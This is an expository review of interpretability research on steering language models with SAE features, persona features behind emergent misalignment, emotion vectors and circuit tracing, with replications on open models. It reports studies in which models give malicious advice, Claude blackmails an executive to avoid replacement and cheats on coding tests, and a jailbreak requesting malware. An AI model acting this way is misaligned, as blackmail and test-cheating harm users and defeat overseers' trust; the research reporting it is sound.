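To steer the model, they split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed the bridge feature at a chosen value, and put the two parts back together. They did this at every token. This method is known as clamping. A simpler method adds the feature's direction at a fixed strength, regardless of how active the feature already is. If v is the feature's direction (with length 1), z its current activation and c the chosen strength, the two methods are:

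clamping: x → x + (c − z)v

adding: x → x + cv

Clamping a feature to c and adding c to it have the same effect when the feature's activation z is 0. If z = 3 and c = 8, clamping adds 5 and brings the feature to 8, while adding c brings it to 11.

Templeton and colleagues measured steering strength in multiples of the feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training data. With the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They typically tried strengths between −10 and 10, and usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

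In the public demo, Claude brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, rather than a hidden instruction or extra training. The announcement does not give the steering strength used in the demo, or any measure of how often the answers mentioned the bridge or how useful they were. Anthropic has also not disclosed the exact layer it changed.

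Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison with another method. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had already worked, and built another steering vector for each from one or two examples of the concept. These vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. They warned that with more examples, other methods might match or beat features. Bhalla (2024) mentions Golden Gate Claude as a compelling example, but calls the link between interpreting a model and controlling it "tenuous in practice".

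### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *AxBench*. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each model. For each layer, they sampled 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia, then tried to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

GPT-4o mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

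score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, the score is zero. Otherwise it is 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to calculate the score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
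| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature, adding | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature, clamping | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a steering direction from labelled examples. Difference in means takes the average activation on text that contains the concept and subtracts the average on text that doesn't. SAE features scored higher than some methods, including steering with a linear probe's direction (0.10), but much lower than prompting.

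Clamping, the method Anthropic used, did even worse than adding. Wu and colleagues also noticed that weak clamping had much the same effect as strong clamping, making the model mention the concept more and follow instructions less. This may be because their printed formula for clamping leaves out the cutoff that sets weak activations to zero. Without the cutoff, an inactive feature's value can be well below zero, so replacing it with even a small positive number could change the model's activations a lot. If their code matches the printed formula, the clamping scores are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's version works.

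Wu and colleagues accept that the low scores are partly due to the feature labels. Small or older OpenAI models wrote most of these labels, which tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. So Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the average AUC for detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve the steering score. What activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect, as with the business-competition feature that made Gemma write about war.

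### Choosing features more carefully

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had tested poorly labelled features. They looked for features in Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries that fired on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled each feature with the tag it matched best. They then removed features unlikely to affect the output, using a score from Arad and colleagues (2025), and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

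They steered the model by clamping features and scored its answers as AxBench does. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but below prompting. On the concept score alone, most of the gap with prompting disappeared.

The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors feature steering, because the LoRA scores come from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags are easier to write about. But easier tags can't explain the whole improvement, because the features chosen by Jørgensen and Hansen's method still steered better than randomly chosen ones when they kept the original Neuronpedia labels.

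They also write that they chose a steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all features. But AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, so this can't account for the difference.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (November 2025), Louapre tried to reproduce the Golden Gate demo with a different landmark. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and SAEs from an earlier project on persona features. A search on Neuronpedia found only one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of the model's 32 layers. This was feature 21576, with a maximum activation of 4.77.

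Louapre first tried adding the feature's direction by hand, but the strength that worked depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When Llama was asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 it clearly mentioned the tower.

Louapre understood Anthropic to have used steering strengths of 5 to 10 times the feature's maximum activation, although Templeton and colleagues give no fixed rule. For this feature, that would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish.

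The size of Llama's activations helps explain why. Louapre found that the length of the residual stream vector roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. Adding a vector of length 25 to 50 would therefore overwhelm whatever the model had computed so far.

To find a better strength, Louapre tested a range of values on 50 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged the outputs using AxBench's three scores. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write text like "E E E E E". The best results came from a narrow range of strengths around half the typical length of the layer's activation vector, or about twice the feature's maximum activation.

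Louapre then ran the best setting on 400 new prompts. For comparison, an unsteered Llama received an instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is 1.00, but the model's overall score was only 0.44. The reason is that Louapre, like Wu and colleagues, calculated the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. Three invented answers show how much this matters:

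| Invented answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but clumsy, no mention of the tower | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Repetitive text about the tower | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful but clumsy, with a brief mention | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The averages in the bottom row look mediocre but acceptable, even though two of the three answers failed completely on at least one measure. In the real experiment, the average score was 0.44. An answer without a zero scores at least 1, so at most 44% of the answers avoided a zero, and at least 56% failed completely on at least one measure. The prompted model scored 1.67.

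### Clamping, repetition and extra features

Louapre next replaced adding with clamping at the same strength. The model mentioned the tower more, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma. Louapre suggests that clamping might stop the feature from activating too strongly once the model has started writing about the tower, or that it might counteract other features that suppress the topic. The first explanation fits the formulas better, because at the same strength clamping never pushes harder than adding.

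Much of the poor fluency came from repetition. The share of repeated three-token sequences correlated at about −0.9 with the fluency score. Louapre therefore made the model's word choices less random and added a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. Fluency improved, and the model mentioned the tower as much as before. Wu and colleagues had decided against such a penalty because it doesn't resemble normal use. The penalty also acts on the output rather than the feature, so the gain isn't evidence of the feature's quality.

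Finally, Louapre steered several Eiffel Tower features at once, using an automatic search to look for the best combination of strengths. Of the 19 candidate features across the model, eight were in the middle layers. Steering two or all eight of these was only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction following rose a little, but mentions of the tower fell slightly. The features may duplicate each other, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy.

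Louapre gives no numbers for the improved scores, but mentions that steering still produced a zero on about 20% of prompts. That figure must describe an improved version, since at least 56% of the earlier answers had a zero. It implies an overall score between 0.8 and 1.6, a large improvement on 0.44 but still below the prompted model's score.

### Why Claude seemed easier to steer

Claude 3 Sonnet is probably much larger than any model in these experiments, and larger models may tolerate steering better. The AxBench results weakly support this, because clamping scored twice as high on Gemma 2 9B as on 2B. However, the SAEs for the 2B model came from the version before chat training, which may have hurt its score. Adding scored about the same on both models, and the gap with prompting was larger on 9B.

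Anyone with enough hardware could run the AxBench test on a bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, because its SAE is public. Goodfire has demonstrated steering on this model. In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate steered behaviours, such as talking like a pirate, from 0 to 10. Those ratings can't be compared with AxBench scores.

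There is better evidence that the choice of feature matters. Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, while Wu and colleagues sampled their features from a list. Louapre's feature may also have been narrower than Anthropic's. In the Neuronpedia examples that Louapre reproduces, its activation always peaks on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel", so it may respond to the name as well as the tower.

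Two coffee features in Llama 3.1 8B have similar labels but behave differently. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested both with the Llama Scope dictionaries in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Turning up the layer 18 feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. The layer 29 feature activated on both "coffee" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead, which a reader would not expect from the label "references to coffee".

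The undisclosed settings could also explain why steering still worked in Claude at such high strengths. Outsiders can't tell from "ten times the maximum" how large the push was compared with the rest of the activation. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was about a third of the typical vector length, so ten times that is more than three times the typical length. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude was only 5% of the typical length, ten times the maximum would be half the length, which is about what worked best in Llama. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

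The demo may also have damaged Claude's answers more than people noticed. Ronge and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues, which found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 barely lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score on a broad knowledge test. The bridge example in the paper used 10, outside that range. Ronge and colleagues add that steering a feature could leave the score unchanged only because the feature has little effect on the model. Nobody has published AxBench-style scores for Golden Gate Claude, and people mostly shared its funniest answers, so its average answer may have been much worse than its reputation suggests.

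### Whether the features are causal and whether they give good control

Louapre confirmed on Llama that a dictionary can contain a feature for one landmark, and that turning it up makes the model write about that landmark. Ronge and colleagues got a similar result with coffee. None of these researchers had any connection to Anthropic, but their experiments don't test Claude's own bridge feature, and all the evidence for that feature comes from Anthropic. The public demo was a harder test than the examples in the paper because users chose the prompts, but they had to trust Anthropic's account of how it was steering the model.

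The claim that features give good control over a model needs qualifying. Templeton and colleagues called steering "remarkably effective", but on Gemma most features sampled by label steered badly. Carefully chosen features did much better, but prompting still won every comparison, all of which were run by groups unconnected to Anthropic. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to match, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, and that Anthropic never claimed features would beat it. The more serious problem is that the same setting can work on one prompt and produce gibberish on the next. Anthropic suggested steering features related to deception and dangerous code, which would require much more consistent results than anyone has shown on an open-weight model.

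## Looking for persona and emotion features in open models

The Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude wrote about, while two later findings concern a model's character. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few SAE features can make GPT-4o act like a villain. Anthropic reported in 2026 that vectors for emotions such as desperation make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail and cheat. Outsiders have looked for both effects in open-weight models and have so far found much better evidence for the persona features than for the emotion vectors.

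### OpenAI's persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

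To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour, and recorded each feature's average activation.
2. They ranked all 2.1 million features by how much that average had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
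4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The most effective feature was number 10 in the ranking, which they named "toxic persona". It activates on quotes from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and turning it down in the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

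The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including villains. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the villains because they make bad advice more likely, and this also brings out the rest of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in the misaligned models, and that turning some of them back up re-aligns the models.

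### Persona features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, describe a similar project that they began on Anthropic's fellowship programme and dropped when OpenAI published. They trained SAEs on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. They averaged each model's activations at the last token before its reply, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and looked for the SAE features whose directions were closest to the difference.

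Some of the features they found closely resemble OpenAI's. One in Llama is active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character. When they amplified this feature and offered Llama one wish, its answer was a nuclear meltdown. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Ablating ten such features at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers in both models, though not to zero. Arditi and Chen don't report what happens when ten other features are ablated, so this is weaker evidence than it could be.

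They were also surprised that Llama's features became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. Part of the change may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, avoided this problem by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. They used existing SAEs for four models, including Arditi and Chen's for Llama and Qwen. They picked 25 to 39 of the features that had changed most in each model, choosing mainly by label, and steered with each feature. A judge model rated 240 answers per setting, and they applied OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent answers.

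| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

(The fine-tuning rates here come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives lower ones for Llama and Qwen.)

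Anyone who steers with enough features will find a few that cause misalignment, so the features chosen by label need to be compared with random ones. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of features that had changed most. The highest misalignment rate for each feature averaged 0.2% or less among the random features, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% among the chosen ones. The chosen features' averages are low because most of those features had no effect. This control covered three models but not Gemma 3 27B, which had the 62% result.

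Turning down one Gemma 2 feature also cut misaligned answers to about 1%, whichever field the bad advice came from. But turning down the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models. A feature can evidently cause misalignment without being the one that fine-tuning relied on. The size of the rise in a feature's activity also did not predict how well it steered.

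Three of the four effective Llama features, and one of the five in Qwen, were already on Arditi and Chen's lists, so two ways of searching a dictionary led to some of the same features. Because both groups used the same SAEs, this overlap doesn't show that a second dictionary would contain those features.

Vetter and colleagues also tested OpenAI's idea that the personas come from the original training text. They searched a million web pages for those that most activated the effective features, and many were about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages, tidied up and presented as answers, mostly made the models incoherent. But when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, training on them made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with up to 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. So the content of the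 pages matters, but so does the format or GPT-4o mini's wording.

Vetter and colleagues, who were unconnected to OpenAI, confirmed the general claim that models have persona features which can cause and reduce emergent misalignment. They used the same kind of feature and the same intervention as OpenAI, with a suitable control. The stronger claim that these features explain emergent misalignment needs qualification, because ablating them doesn't remove all of it and the features that cause it most effectively often fail to reverse it. No one outside OpenAI has tested the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o itself.

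### Misalignment directions found without SAEs

Other researchers skip the dictionary and compute a single direction, the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. According to Vetter and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues found that these directions converge when models are fine-tuned on different subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined which attention heads contribute to the direction in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. Three of the top five heads were in the same places in every version. But all three versions started from the same model, so this is weak evidence about whether Llama or GPT-4o would use similar heads.

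In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a direction from one Qwen2.5 model to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. Ablating a model's own direction had a larger effect, roughly halving a misalignment rate of 21%.

These results support the idea that a few directions matter, and the random directions are a good control. But an average difference could combine a toxic persona, sarcasm and several other features, so it can't show whether OpenAI divided up or labelled the features correctly.

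### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made their emotion vectors from averaged activations rather than an SAE, much as Anthropic did for concept injection. They used 205,200 short stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1,200 for each of 171 emotions) and removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

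They next looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most, known as principal components. The first component roughly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones (valence), and the second separates intense ones from calm ones (arousal). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, and expected that even a simple model of word meanings might show something similar.

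They also make a stronger claim, that the vectors influence Claude's behavior. In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and they turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that were more active on well-liked activities also tended to raise ratings more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

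In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The experiment used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone.

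Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. As they moved from subtracting to adding "desperate", the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. "Calm" had the opposite effect in both experiments, so the results probably don't come from disturbing the model in general. But "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects don't simply depend on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

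The steering strengths are easier to copy than those for Golden Gate Claude because Sofroniew and colleagues give them as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream vector. They used a strength of only 0.05 to get the blackmail rates above.

### The structure of emotions in open models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's published method as closely as possible on the version of Gemma 2 27B without chat training, using new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer stories and two small chat models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

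| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The Apertus and Gemma 4 figures are slightly inflated because they are the best results from many layers and two sets of stories. Hollowell chose the layer in advance.

Valence clearly recurs, but arousal does so less reliably. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the arousal correlation was only 0.21 when Apertus wrote the stories instead of Gemma. Hollowell found an arousal correlation of 0.67 but did not count it as a replication, because the median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found a strong valence component in Gemma 4 31B, but the second component separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones.

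Hollowell also averaged Gemma's stored vectors for the words in the stories, to check how much of the structure exists before the model processes them. The correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Much of the valence result therefore reflects which words appear in happy and sad stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected.

The vectors pick out emotional passages in ordinary text, but not very precisely. Hollowell found that 53% of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% of random directions. So the word highlighted in a chart of emotion activations may not be what the vector is responding to.

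### Steering emotions in open models

Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tried steering, but Hong (2026) did in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, which repeated Anthropic's preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with all 171 emotions. Before steering, the correlations were almost the same as Claude's. For example, the correlation between the "hostile" vector's activation on an activity and that activity's rating was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

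Steering gave the opposite result. The emotions most active on well-liked activities lowered ratings the most (r = −0.96), and only 3 of 35 emotions changed ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to Llama, which seems to rate harmful activities much lower when steered towards a positive emotion. In a smaller trial with fewer kinds of activity, all ten emotions tested had changed ratings in the expected direction.

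Steering had tiny effects, with "content" changing ratings by −4.6 points and "hostile" by +0.7. Hong nevertheless treats the strong correlation as evidence that the vectors have a causal effect. Hong points out that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the "content" effect is about 46 times smaller than Claude's "blissful" effect, which leaves a factor of about 13 unexplained. One possible reason is that Hong steered at a single layer, while Anthropic steered at several. Hong also reports no test with random vectors, which would show whether they produce shifts of similar size.

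*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B.

| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early version) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 89% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 91% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 82% |

All three changes are in the expected direction, but the write-up doesn't report the number of trials or a result for a random vector. With 100 trials per row, each rate would have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The write-up attributes the small effects to Gemma's high starting rate, which could explain why blackmail hardly rose but not why adding "calm" lowered it by only 4 points.

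Groups unconnected to Anthropic have confirmed that valence organises emotion vectors in other models, but the claim about arousal is only partly supported. The claim that emotion vectors drive preferences is also only partly supported, because the one outside test reproduced the correlations but not the direction of the steering effect. The effects on blackmail and cheating remain untested, since the Gemma result is too weak to count either way and no outside group seems to have repeated the cheating experiment. A useful test would need a chat model that blackmails in perhaps a quarter of trials without steering, several hundred trials per setting, and random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors.

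## Rebuilding the circuit-tracing method

Persona features and emotion vectors can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show those steps, and Anthropic's claims about circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku depend on them. Other groups have rebuilt the method on open-weight models, which lets researchers check it separately from the findings about Claude.

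### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small 18-layer model at Anthropic completed correctly with "DAG". They first replaced the model's MLPs with a CLT. This replacement model was only a rough copy. Even with 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. (They had picked prompts on which the original was right but not very confident.)

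To match the original model's output exactly on one prompt, they ran that model and recorded the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction. They added each difference back as an error node, a fixed quantity that nothing else in the graph explains. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the vectors. These corrections guarantee the same output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

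Freezing these parts makes one active feature's effect on a later one linear. Each effect becomes an edge in the graph, and its size is the first feature's activation times a weight. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation for per-layer transcoders (the single-layer kind in Gemma Scope). With a CLT, the weight also has to include every layer that the first feature writes to before the second one reads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so edges of 3, −1 and 1 give an input of 3.

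The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. In the finished graph, features for each word lead to features for saying its first letter, which lead to features for saying "DAG".

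The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for "Digital" to the negative of their normal values, and the features for saying "DA" became less active, as expected from the graph.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed, because the intervention uses the same weights as the graph. Indirect effects are the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also reduce C. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted from the graph and the effect of ablating a feature. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. The researchers also typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest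 effect.

### The replacement score

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. To calculate it, researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 100%. Edges of 3, −1 and 1 become 60%, 20% and 20%. They then follow every path back from the output until it reaches a token or an error node.

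This invented graph has two features:

| Node | Explained input | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 80%, from feature B | 20% |
| Feature B | 50%, from feature A | 50% |
| Feature A | 100%, from a token in the prompt | 0% |

The only path back to the prompt carries 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.40. A second measure, the completeness score, averages the explained shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

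(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.73

A graph can therefore account for most of each step but less than half of the whole chain. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got almost the same completeness with a CLT (0.80) as with per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the transcoders. Much of that gap is probably due to the CLT's shorter paths, since each extra step is another chance for an error to enter.

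Neither score measures whether the transcoders do the same calculation as the MLPs they replace.

### Who rebuilt it

The most widely used version is the circuit-tracer library. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe running it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders for the larger ones. Hanna and Piotrowski built the library as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their two co-authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, had led the original work.

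Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat a finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a model has separate features for an idea and for the language it is writing in. Gemma 2 2B continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph contained basketball features and Spanish features. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". They show only one continuation, which illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

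EleutherAI wrote its own library, Attribute, which supports CLTs, and Goodfire wrote a third version for its own use. In August 2025 these groups, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Decode published a joint report on Neuronpedia. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that the rebuilds reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though some parts of the graphs were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing.

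The joint report also compares types of transcoder with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, though the difference was not dramatic. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

Skip transcoders, which had done well on label scores and prediction loss, did not have better replacement scores than plain transcoders on GPT-2, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the direct path from input to output passes on errors from earlier layers.

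They also tried fine-tuning a set of skip transcoders so that the whole replacement model would imitate GPT-2's predictions more closely. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when both give every possible next token the same probability.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
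| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

After fine-tuning, the replacement model imitated the original model much better, but its graphs explained slightly less. Lindsey and colleagues think giving more weight to accurate reconstruction during fine-tuning might have avoided the drop. Still, the result means that how well a replacement model matches the original's predictions is a poor guide to the quality of its graphs.

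Training a CLT has since become easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that was used to train one on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours with eight H100 chips. The paper reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama. In November 2026, a ByteDance-led team released a CLT for Qwen3 8B. Until then, the largest model with a public CLT had about 2 billion parameters.

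### Checking the method against a known circuit

A good test of a circuit-finding tool is whether it finds a circuit researchers already know from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies this test to the "greater-than" task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna (later a co-author of circuit-tracer), Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

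Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. It picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten likeliest answers, then varied the starting year and measured which answers each feature promoted. These are five of the features it describes:

| Feature | Starting years that matter | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
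| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

The CLT found features that promote large numbers, as the 2023 study had, without that study's laborious experiments. But feature 425104, which has the most influence on the answer "18", hardly makes a comparison, since it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. The next two features in the table respond to so few starting years that they look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule.

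Other features seem irrelevant or unhelpful. Feature 402486 favours small numbers, which are often wrong, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. The parity detector, 399423, ranked 6th of 146 for the answer "20", although the task doesn't depend on whether a year is even. In ordinary text, the detector is most active in phrases like "pros and cons" and "right or wrong", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

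GPT-2 may actually use this mixture of rules of thumb, or the CLT may have broken one general calculation into special cases because its training rewards using few features at a time. Lindsey and colleagues think the second explanation is likely for the narrow features. Goodfire's experiment can't show which explanation is right. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many prompts, and Goodfire measured each feature's direct effect on the output without ablating any features.

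### Where the graphs fail

Error nodes are the most obvious problem. Lindsey and colleagues write that there are often too many of them to trace the important circuits. Ameisen and colleagues describe a jailbreak that asks for malware in scrambled capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why Claude refused. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones that matter for safety, and a CLT is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data.

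The errors also seem to be concentrated in the middle of the model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when every layer could use the same number of features, the Qwen3 CLT left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 of 36, compared with under 4% in the last layer. Letting the CLT use more of its features on the hard layers reduced the unexplained share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

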